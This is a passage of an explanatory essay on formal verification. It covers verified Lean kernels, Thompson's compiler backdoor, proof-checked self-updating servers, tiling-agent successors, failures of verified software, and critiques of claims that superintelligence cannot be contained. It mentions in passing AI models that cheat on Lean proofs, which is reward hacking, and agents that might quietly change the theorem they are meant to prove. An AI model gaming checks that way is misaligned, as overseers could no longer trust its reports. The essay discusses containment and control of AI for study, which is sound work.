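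*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between two people who work with such tools. Max predicts that within a year, experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw in a false AI-written proof, because training by trial and error keeps producing models that cheat and Lean is an attractive place to train them. Thomas, who writes and reviews extensions for Lean, also expects cheating but thinks experts will spot it, because such tricks tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Expert review helps mathematicians, but a router that installs updates automatically has no experts to ask, so its checker must be right the first time.

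### Checkers with proofs of their own

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proven result to be true of the running system. It includes the checker, and one way to shrink it is to verify the checker.

Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, first asked Claude on 30 July to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Even if the checker contained mistakes, any proof it accepted would be correct. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, so he abandoned it.

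His next checker, con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his supervision. The theorem is that for any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts, there are sets that make all of them true. Nothing can make a contradiction true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of one. De Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (15 October 2026) that Lean now came with four additional kernels, including nanoda and con-leche.

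This removes programming mistakes in con-leche's code from the trusted base. It also resolves doubts about Lean's logic, provided that set theory is consistent. An assumption is unavoidable because con-leche checks proofs in the same logic that the proof about con-leche uses. Without one, that proof would prove, in Lean's logic, that the same logic is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless the logic is inconsistent.

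The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. Running con-leche on its own proof would add little assurance, since a checker that accepted everything would accept that proof too. The official kernel and con-leche also share a compiler and a runtime, and the August bug with the overflowing counter shows that a fault in the runtime can make a kernel fail even when the kernel's own code is correct.

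The fourth new kernel, con-ron, is meant to deal with this. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron depends on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and on Aeneas's description of Rust being correct. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both sets of tools, so he recommends checking a proof with both kernels. Someone who does this still relies on the processor, the operating system and the consistency of set theory, and has to read the theorem to check that it states what they wanted to know.

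Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, and it was one of the tools Lean users used in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura warns that separate checkers don't yet scale well to developments of tens of millions of lines, but a proof about a packet parser is tiny by comparison.

### A compiler that inserts a back door

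People usually write programs in a language they can read, and a compiler turns this source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could betray them:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
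2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Compile this once and install the resulting machine code as the new compiler.
4. Restore the original source code.

Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the password program now finds nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help either, because the installed compiler puts both changes back. A proof about the password program's source code would be valid, and the secret password would still work.

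One answer is a verified compiler, which comes with a proof that the machine code does only what the source code allows. But the verified compiler must itself be compiled. CompCert's developers rely on an ordinary compiler for this step. The developers of CakeML, another verified compiler, ran it on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so they have a theorem about the resulting machine code. Kumar, who wrote the Collatz disproof, worked on CakeML and co-authored Candle, a verified proof checker whose correctness theorem likewise covers its machine code.

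The other answer is to prove things about the machine code itself, as Necula and Lee did for their packet filters. If a back door violates the safety policy, no valid proof exists for the code that contains it. People have also proved things about the machine code of larger programs, but this takes more work because machine code has lost most of the structure that makes source code easy to reason about.

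Compiler engineers often use a related method that takes less work, which is to check individual translations. The tool Alive2 compares a piece of code before and after an optimisation and tries to prove that the change was correct. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, point out that Alive2 can have bugs too, and that the dangerous ones, where it accepts a wrong translation, are hard to find because the compiler makes so few mistakes to test it on. They therefore generated random functions, altered each one slightly, and kept the pairs that gave different results when run, which Alive2 should never accept.

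Even then, somebody had to compile some program without a proof, if only the checker. David A. Wheeler worked out a test for that case. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, the final machine code should match it bit for bit. Thompson's back door would go undetected only if it were in the unrelated compiler as well.

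### Installing an update

Software changes, and a proof about version 1 tells us nothing about version 2. Suppose the server that copies packets has to accept updates over the network, from anyone, without a human to approve them. Its builder can arrange the following:

1. The server keeps its specification and its proof checker in memory that no update can alter.
2. Somebody sends new code, along with a proof that this code meets the specification.
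3. The server copies both into memory that nothing outside can write to. It works out the proof obligations from the copied code and runs the checker on the proof.
4. If the proof fails, or if checking it takes longer than a set limit, the server deletes the copy and carries on with the old version.
5. If the proof passes, the server installs exactly the code it checked.

The copy in step 3 prevents an attacker from submitting good code and swapping it for bad code after the check. The proof also has to account for the data that the old version leaves behind. If version 1 guarantees only that every stored packet has at most 64 bytes, a proof for version 2 can't start by assuming that they all have at most 32.

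The specification needs a clause about updates, since otherwise version 2 could meet it and then install any code at all as version 3. The clause should require each version to hand over control only to code that the checker has accepted. Then "the running code has a valid proof" is an invariant that holds through any number of updates, and the trusted base doesn't grow. If the checker is sound, every update it accepts meets the specification, no matter how many an attacker submits.

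The checker is now exposed to malicious proofs, so it should be as simple as the job allows. Proofs about a packet parser need only a small part of the mathematics that Lean can express, and Necula and Lee's five-page checker has far fewer places for a bug than Lean's kernel. A builder who needs Lean can require several kernels to accept each proof.

The owners may eventually want to replace the checker, perhaps with a faster one. They can ask for a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one would have accepted, much as con-ron has a proof that it follows con-leche. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof is only about what two programs do with a piece of text. It doesn't have to show that the theorems they accept are true.

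Changing the specification is different. If the owners discover that it doesn't cover timing leaks, for example, they can add a requirement, and the server can check a proof that the new specification implies the old one. But if they want to permit something the old specification forbade, no proof can establish whether that is a good idea. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and an attacker who steals that person's credentials can make the same change.

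### An AI that builds its successor

The commenter who corrected elspood on LessWrong also mentioned that Löb's theorem sets real limits for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", AI systems that approve the construction of successors much like themselves.

In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only after it has proved, in some formal system, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system, but finds proofs much faster. It can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. So it needs a general argument:

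1. The successor will take an action only if the system proves that the action serves the goal.
2. If the system proves that an action serves the goal, then it does.
3. So everything the successor does will serve the goal.

The agent can establish the first step by studying the successor's code. But by Löb's theorem, it can prove the second step for a particular action only if its system already proves that the action serves the goal. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one that uses a weaker system, if its own system proves the weaker one sound. That successor would need an even weaker system for the next generation, and in a straightforward hierarchy of this kind, there is eventually no weaker system left to use.

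The server avoids this because its specification requires each version to hand over only to code that the checker has accepted, which can be proved directly. If the specification also required all later versions to be safe, the proof for version 2 would need the step from "the checker will accept version 3" to "version 3 will be safe", and it would get stuck there, as the agent does. The people who built the server take that step themselves when they decide to trust the checker.

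An AI could use the same arrangement and require its successors to act only on valid proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a more general approach, in which an agent approves a successor as it would any other action, by showing that the consequences are good. Their paper gives technical ways around the obstacle in some simple settings, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

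Benja Fallenstein later constructed an endless sequence of sound systems in which each proves the next one consistent. No system in the sequence can prove that all of them are consistent, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar added a principle of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" to the proof assistant HOL4, with self-replacing systems in mind. This required an extra axiom about very large infinite sets, so part of the trust still comes from outside the system.

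In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability in a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. For any computable limit on proof length, the probability it assigns to its own axioms producing no contradiction within that limit approaches 1. It also learns to rely on its own later probabilities in a precise sense. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a high probability isn't a proof. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and the method needs far too much computation to use in practice. It also doesn't specify how an agent should choose its actions, so it left open how a real AI, with limited time and uncertain knowledge of the world, should decide whether to hand over to a successor.

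## What has been proved about real software, and how proven software has failed

The proof about a 64-byte buffer fits on a page. Real programs are thousands of times longer than that example, and until recently very few teams had the resources to prove anything about them.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The best-known case is seL4, a kernel that isolates programs from one another. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4's developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about two lines of verified code per person per working day.

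This first proof, finished in 2009, showed that the C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) reports that during this work the team found 144 bugs in early versions of the kernel, about 150 problems in the design, and about 150 more in the specification. So about two thirds of the mistakes were in the design and specification rather than the code.

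Understanding the result takes effort too. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week on the main theorem before he could give two lectures about it. They use his experience to suggest that people with less expertise may struggle more. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explains that the proofs don't guarantee this.

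Work on the seL4 proofs has continued since 2009 because new features and new types of processor need new proofs. In June 2026, Proofcraft finished the main correctness proof for a configuration called MCS, so far only for RISC-V processors. MCS lets critical and less critical programs share a machine, as they do in cars, and it had been a priority for years. On 64-bit Arm, the proofs of isolation are now complete, but work on the proof about how the system starts up has only begun. To support several processor cores, the team is extending the proofs to a setup in which each core runs its own copy of seL4.

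A proof can also restrict how people use the software. Until June 2026, seL4's proof about information flow required a schedule compiled into the kernel, so each group of programs had a fixed share of processor time while the system ran. Proofcraft then added and verified a way to switch between several fixed schedules, such as one with long turns while the system boots and another with short turns afterwards. Murray and van Oorschot call such restrictions side effects of the proof. If an owner ignores them, the theorem is still valid but no longer applies to that machine.

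Proving something about a design takes much less work than proving it about code. Category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction its developers' blockchain system accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025. It covered a model of the system, so a programmer could still have made mistakes when turning the model into code.

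### 123 libraries that already existed

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs, written by Claude, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the method as turning tests into proofs.

The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing: running a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. For each library, OSS-Fuzz has one or more small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. Claude's task was to prove that no input causes a crash, which fuzzing cannot do because it checks only the inputs it tries.

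EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property more exactly. Each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers insert to stop the program if something is wrong). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could have established this.

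The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The trusted base still includes the proof checker, the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of the parts of Linux the programs use, and the statement of the property.

Reports differ on how long the proofs are. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the figure at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion in passing. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of seL4's proof. The difference in length overstates the difference in achievement, because the property is far simpler than seL4's and nothing pushes an AI to keep proofs short. A proof checker can still check a proof of any length.

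A user of one of these libraries gets less than the headline suggests, in three ways:

- The property says nothing about correct results. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could pass.
- The proof covers only what the test program calls. An application that uses another function of the same library, or runs it in several threads at once, has no guarantee.
- Anthropic built the test programs for RISC-V with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, with a larger version called glibc.

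Chlipala argues that, within those limits, the result still rules out code injection through the 239 test programs, because an attacker who could run arbitrary code could make the program crash.

Moving such proofs to ordinary computers is hard but seems possible. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started on x86 in mid-September 2026, and by 30 October they had a proof about one complete program that uses glibc. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 takes more work because, before a program's own code starts, glibc runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl does on RISC-V. On the processor they used, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's has 14 and 4.

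Leip also lists narrow assumptions. The processor must match the one in the team's test machine, Linux must never refuse the program's requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem even allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, though it limits what the program may do before that.

### Signal's messaging code

Google DeepMind's project, published in November 2026, covered a single library but proved much more about it. libsignal is the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system with three parts:

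1. An AI agent, guided by people, writes the specification in Lean.
2. A formal description of 64-bit Arm machine code determines what the compiled program does.
3. A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved.

The last condition prevents an agent from making its job easier by quietly changing the theorem.

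According to the news report *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the team compiled libsignal with the standard Rust compiler and worked on the compiled program. Several AI models helped turn Signal's security goals into formal statements, and people reviewed every statement. The project took four weeks and produced ten theorems.

The proofs cover the handshake, in which two phones first agree on a secret key, and the "ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. One theorem concerns forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a key today can't read earlier messages. Another concerns post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation becomes private again after an attacker has had temporary access to a phone. Others establish that the handshake stays secret and that the other person is who they appear to be. Earlier proofs about protocols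 like Signal's mostly concerned the design. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe theirs as the first to connect design-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The paper says the proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but the summary of DeepMind's blog post (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* gives "over three million". Both can be true, but the paper's figure is better to use because it is more specific and describes the whole development. The blog post may count only part of the proof, or an earlier version.

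The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to get right. That number is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the result than the length of the proofs, which are 250 times longer. The specifications and descriptions are still three times the length of seL4's entire C code, so they could contain an unnoticed mistake.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only a small program built around the library for one-to-one conversations, not all of libsignal. They exclude group chats, the phone apps, key generation, the use of one account on several devices, and leaks through timing or power use. They also assume that the underlying encryption methods are secure.

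Google called the method computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

### Why finished code matters

Both projects started with code that other people had written for ordinary reasons, not together with a proof. Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about such code, because the theorem is about a procedure that works for every program, and libsignal is one program. Its programmers had reasons for believing that each part works, and the agents could reconstruct enough of those reasons to complete a proof.

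OSS-Fuzz had been removing bugs from its libraries for years, and cryptographers have studied Signal's design closely, so these were favourable cases and don't show that every existing program is provable. The count of 123 includes only the libraries with proofs, so it isn't a success rate.

Sometimes a proof can't be completed because the theorem is false. In some libraries, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. It patched them and then proved the patched versions safe, so the guarantee for those libraries doesn't cover the old code.

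DeepMind's agents found no new flaws in Signal. To test whether they would have noticed one, the team took two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago and put them back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

Apple had a similar experience without relying on AI-written proofs. In May 2026 it published proofs about two new encryption algorithms in corecrypto, the library that handles encryption on more than 2.5 billion Apple devices. Its engineers first translated the C code by hand into a simpler language and used a tool to confirm that the translation matched. Another tool translated the result into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. There the engineers proved that it computes what the official standard requires, which took more than 50,000 steps. Some routines also have faster versions, hand-written in machine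 instructions, and the engineers proved that each does the same as the C routine it replaces.

The work uncovered a missing step in an early version of one algorithm. Without that step, a number could in rare cases grow beyond its expected range and make the output wrong. Apple's existing tests would not have caught this. The engineers also found an error in a proof published by others and fixed the proof for the values they needed.

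In other cases, a proof attempt ends without a theorem. One of Apple's tools couldn't handle every possible message length for the signature algorithm, so the engineers verified the central routine, which processes one block at a time, and relied on testing for the rest. An attempt can be worthwhile even if nobody intends to finish it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked an AI to describe a piece of the company's software formally and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the fixes but add that these don't establish whether the software is now correct.

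### Attacking a verified compression program

Software with finished proofs has still had flaws, and people have looked for them. AI agents used Lean to write and verify lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the same data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, which kirancodes published in spring 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. kirancodes removed all theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and asked Claude to find vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on known flaws in similar programs. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but two other bugs.

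The first is in the part that reads a zip archive's table of contents. It uses the file size recorded in the archive without checking it. If a 156-byte archive records a size of several exabytes, lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. Nobody had proved anything about this part.

The second bug is in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to a small number, and the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes. The data read next can overflow that space. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime works.

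The theorem doesn't guarantee that lean-zip compresses anything, since a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it too. Taken alone, it also doesn't cover data that lean-zip didn't compress, which is what an attacker would send.

### Bugs in a verified compiler

kirancodes compares the result to a famous test of C compilers. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried produced wrong code at some point.

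CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, also produced wrong code, but the errors came from outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which reads and simplifies the C program and had no proof at the time. Others involved a PowerPC instruction that has room for only a 16-bit number. CompCert's description of the processor didn't include this limit, so the compiler sometimes used a number that was too large. All the other compilers had bugs in the parts that optimise the program, but Csmith found none in CompCert's verified versions of these parts, even after about six years of processor time.

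Böhme reports that Kang and colleagues later found two more problems by studying CompCert's proofs. One verified analysis could lead to wrong code when a program was compiled from several source files, a case the specification didn't cover. The other problem came from an axiom about a helper function that wasn't true in practice, so a compiled program could compute something different from its source code.

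### Three distributed systems and an encryption library

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues report 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or caused wrong answers.

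Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, a proof might assume that no message arrives twice when the unverified code does not ensure this. Three were in specifications, and the remaining two were in the verification tools, which could report success even when the proof checker had crashed. None of the bugs found were in the protocols that had been proved correct, which are usually the hardest part of such systems to get right.

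Most of the bugs were thus in a small part of the code, so the researchers knew where to look for more. They built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The encryption library libcrux failed at a similar boundary. Parts of it have proofs, but in late 2025 Filippo Valsorda found that it computed wrong results on some Arm machines. Certain Arm processors have a special instruction that speeds up the calculation, and libcrux includes a short substitute for processors without it. The substitute was wrong, and the proofs didn't cover it. Nadim Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), which discusses this and other flaws in and around the library, argues that the label "formally verified" gave its users false assurance. That complaint seems fair, because a user who calls a library's function can't easily see which lines behind it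 have a proof.

### Leaks that seL4's proof leaves out

In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 lets information flow between programs only where its policy permits. Five years later, the processor flaw Spectre became public. It allows programs to read each other's secrets on many machines, including ones that run seL4.

Murray and van Oorschot explain the flaw with two lines of C. The first checks that a number i is within the bounds of an array, and the second reads element i. A modern processor predicts that the check will pass, reads the element before the check finishes, and discards the result if the prediction was wrong. But the read has already changed the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Another program can measure which data now loads quickly and infer what the first program read.

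Böhme overstates the case in writing that Spectre violates the property proved for seL4. The theorem covers storage channels, in which one program reads something that another has written, and excludes leaks through timing. The proof's description of the processor omits the caches and speculative execution that Spectre uses, so the 2013 theorem still holds. Users' passwords can still leak, but the people who repair the system should look for the fault in the description of the processor rather than in the 8,700 lines of C.

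The Rowhammer attack exploits a flaw of the same kind as Spectre. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the rows next to it. Nearly every proof about software assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.

A security proof can depend on many such assumptions. Sancus and VRASED, two small security architectures meant to protect sensitive code on simple devices, both came with proofs. Bognar and colleagues, whose work Böhme summarises, identified nine assumptions in them that could fail in practice and demonstrated an attack for each. They also identified seven things an attacker could do that the proofs did not cover.

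### Was undecidability ever the cause?

The flaws described here have four kinds of cause:

| Software | What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Archive reader trusts a false file size | Unverified part |
| lean-zip | Lean's runtime reserves too little memory | False assumption about the environment |
| CompCert | Front end misreads some programs | Unverified part |
| CompCert | Number too large for a PowerPC instruction | False assumption about the environment |
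| CompCert | Wrong code for programs with several source files | Wrong specification |
| CompCert | Untrue axiom about a helper function | False assumption about the environment |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 11 bugs in network and disk code | Unverified part |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 3 bugs in specifications | Wrong specification |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 2 bugs in verification tools | Checker bug |
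| libcrux | Wrong substitute for an Arm instruction | Unverified part |
| seL4 | Spectre leaks secrets through the cache | False assumption about the environment |
| Sancus, VRASED | Nine untrue assumptions and seven missing attacks | False assumption about the environment |

Some of these could go in a different row. For example, seL4's specification omits timing by design, so Spectre could also count as a gap in the specification.

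None of the flaws came from undecidability, which can't make a finished proof wrong. Undecidability means that for some programs nobody can find a proof, or that a checker has to reject some safe ones. In either case the developers know they have no theorem. In all these cases the developers had their proofs, and the flaws were in something the proofs either assumed or didn't cover.

The limitation Apple ran into is the closest thing to an effect of undecidability. An automatic tool can't handle every loop, and many such tools avoid the problem by considering only inputs of a fixed size. Even this limitation didn't lead to a flaw. The engineers knew which message lengths the proof left out, and with more work they could have covered them by finding an invariant.

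These studies probably understate how often verified software fails, because few people have looked, and only at a handful of systems. Only the Csmith test, which compared CompCert directly with its rivals, can show how much safer the verified parts are than ordinary code. Still, the researchers using Csmith, Fonseca's team and Claude all tried hard to break verified code, and none found a bug where the proof applied.

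### Can anybody confirm that a system is secure?

Böhme thinks the difficulty is deeper than a list of causes suggests. Calling a system secure means claiming that no attack on it will ever succeed, and Böhme argues that such a universal claim "can never be confirmed despite all evidence in favor". Böhme compares it to the statement that all swans are white, which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can confirm.

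This is right about testing. After a billion runs without a crash, the next one may still crash. But a proof doesn't rely on examples. The proof about the packet routine covers all 65,536 values of n, though nobody ran the routine, because the text of the program and the rules of the language determine what happens for every value. We have nothing like this for swans, so we can only look at more of them. Böhme accepts this much, and writes that a proof gives a universal guarantee within its formal model if the assumptions hold.

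The objection then applies to the assumptions. One of them is that a real processor follows its formal description, which is a claim about the physical world and is supported by observation. Murray and van Oorschot write that a proof is deductive while a claim that a real system is secure is inductive, so the proof alone can't establish it. A Rowhammer attack shows that the real memory doesn't behave as the proof assumed, but it doesn't refute a sound proof.

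All this applies to everything engineers build. Nobody can be certain that steel will be as strong tomorrow as it is today, but people still calculate whether a bridge will stand. The proof has replaced a claim about thousands of lines of new code, which few people have examined, with claims about processors that millions of people use. The claims about processors are also easier to test, and researchers have compared one formal description of Arm processors with the behaviour of several real chips. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, said in 2009 that the proof takes the C code "out of the equation", so both attackers and defenders have to concentrate on what remains.

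Unlike the wind on a bridge, attackers look for the one situation in which an assumption fails. Billions of processors had done their arithmetic correctly for years before anyone noticed that they were vulnerable to Spectre, so a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence about what happens under attack. Defenders need people who try to break the assumptions, as Bognar and colleagues did.

Böhme's better point is that people often don't know a specification needs a property until somebody exploits its absence. Google's Pixel phones, for example, had a flaw that let anyone who received a cropped screenshot recover the parts that had been cut off. A proof that the cropped picture displays correctly would have been valid but would not have ruled out this flaw. Specifying that the file must depend only on the visible part of the picture could have prevented it, but somebody would have had to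 think of that requirement.

Rice's theorem also appears in a list of fundamental limits in Böhme's paper. Böhme writes that even with a sound procedure, there are properties that we can't demonstrate "for some program", and that this "prevents us from providing guarantees about a deployed software system". The first claim is true, but the second would follow only if the deployed system were one of the programs without a proof. The ten theorems show that the machine code in DeepMind's Signal test wasn't one of them.

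## How to test a published impossibility theorem about AI

Several researchers have used the halting problem or Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can prove advanced AI safe, and others repeat their conclusions. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Rice's theorem among the laws that make universal verification of AI safety impossible. The theorems in these papers are mostly correct, but the conclusions often go beyond what the theorems prove. A reader can test these conclusions by asking whether the theorem is about every program or a particular one, whether the checker may decline to answer, whether the builder may change the program, and whether the obstacle is computability or computing resources. It also matters whether the theorem is about an AI's conduct in the world or about the software it runs on.

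### A machine that could run any program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world according to its output. R must also be able to simulate any other program. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when, and only when, it would harm humans. The paper assumes a precise definition of harm.

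Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which receives a program T and an input I:

```
run T on I
harm humans
```

HaltHarm only simulates T on I before doing harm, so it does harm exactly when T stops. A procedure that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem, as in the reduction for memory safety. The paper concludes that total containment is impossible in principle.

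The theorem is correct, and it is stronger than a statement about arbitrary programs because it applies to one particular program, HaltHarm. No procedure can decide for every input whether HaltHarm will do harm. So it isn't enough to reply that people only care about particular programs.

HaltHarm is dangerous because of its second line. If we change that line to "print 'done'", the new program can still run any program on any input, but it never harms anybody. It also meets the paper's conditions for a superintelligent machine. These require that the machine can simulate any program and that its programming language contains a harmful instruction, but not that the machine uses this instruction. The conclusion that no superintelligence can be contained therefore needs a further assumption, that whether the machine does harm depends on the outcome of the programs it runs, and a builder can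 avoid that dependence.

The definition of containment is also very demanding, because a control strategy that never allows a harmful action still doesn't count if it sometimes blocks a harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate. That is true of a checker that must answer "harmful" or "harmless" for every program, but a sound checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program by rejecting some harmless ones.

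Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that predicting harm requires simulating R, but a proof doesn't need to run the program. The proof about the website that runs visitors' programs in 1,000 memory cells, for example, covers programs that never stop. They also write that we cannot prove that launching a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. A proof that the phone gives the app no way to communicate would rule out most such chains, whatever the app computes, and wouldn't require running it.

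Finally, the paper compares inspecting a superintelligence to the busy beaver problem. In 2021 nobody had determined whether every five-state machine halts, and a superintelligence would have vastly more states, so the paper predicts that it would be harder to inspect. The five-state case has since been settled, but the comparison was already weak because the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Nobody has determined whether Antihydra, a six-state machine, halts, yet the Signal library comes with proofs despite having far more states.

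A month after the paper, CSER published a reply disputing the assumption that a superintelligence has to run arbitrary programs. CSER argues that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for a reason. An AI's builders could likewise design it not to run arbitrary subroutines. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

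This is a good answer, but it is more restrictive than necessary. An AI that writes software or examines suspicious files probably has to run programs that nobody has checked, and its builders can allow this if they isolate those programs.

### Whether Rice's theorem covers intelligence and containment

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes, and that intelligence may depend on more than that function.

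Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. All other traits are syntactic. Rice's theorem shows that every semantic trait is undecidable unless all machines have it or none do.

Speed is syntactic, since anyone can slow a program down without changing its answers. Fox thinks that intelligence partly depends on speed, and asks readers to imagine a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to reply. Moral behaviour may depend on it too. A program that takes an hour to find the right answer is no use to a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between a cliff and two possible collisions. If intelligence and morality require a time limit, they are syntactic, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that they are undecidable.

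Traits that are syntactic in this sense are not necessarily decidable, and Fox leaves open whether they are. Memory safety is an undecidable one, as the reduction from the halting problem showed. Fox's own example is having n states and halting on every input. Fox is right that undecidable syntactic traits exist, but the proof moves from a separate decider for each n to one decider for all n, which is the mistake Rosko warned about. A time limit lets a checker settle any single input by running the program for that long, but there may still be infinitely many inputs.

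Fox's objection works against the claim about superintelligence, where Alfonseca and colleagues relied on Rice's theorem, but it is weaker against their claim about harm, because HaltHarm doesn't require that theorem. Fox defines a contained machine as one that never reveals dangerous information in its output or its steps. This makes containment syntactic, since a machine could write a secret on its tape and erase it without changing its output. But if simulating T on I reveals nothing, a program that runs the simulation and then prints a secret is contained exactly when T never halts on I, so containment in Fox's sense is also undecidable.

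Whether one method works for every machine matters less if people can choose which machines to build. Fox quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote that if the task were to control whatever highly intelligent machine we were given, "we would be toast." Fox describes many of today's AI models as black boxes, and worries that more powerful ones may become so hard to understand that they might as well have come from outer space. That is a reason to build them differently, as the next proposal tries to do.

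### Models built from proven parts

Melo and colleagues start with a judge, a program that takes an AI model's input and output and either approves or rejects the output. For every input, the judge must approve at least one possible output, and it must reject at least one output for some input. They call a model aligned if the judge approves its output on every input.

No procedure can decide for every model whether it is aligned. As in the proof about virus detectors, a model can run any supposed verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

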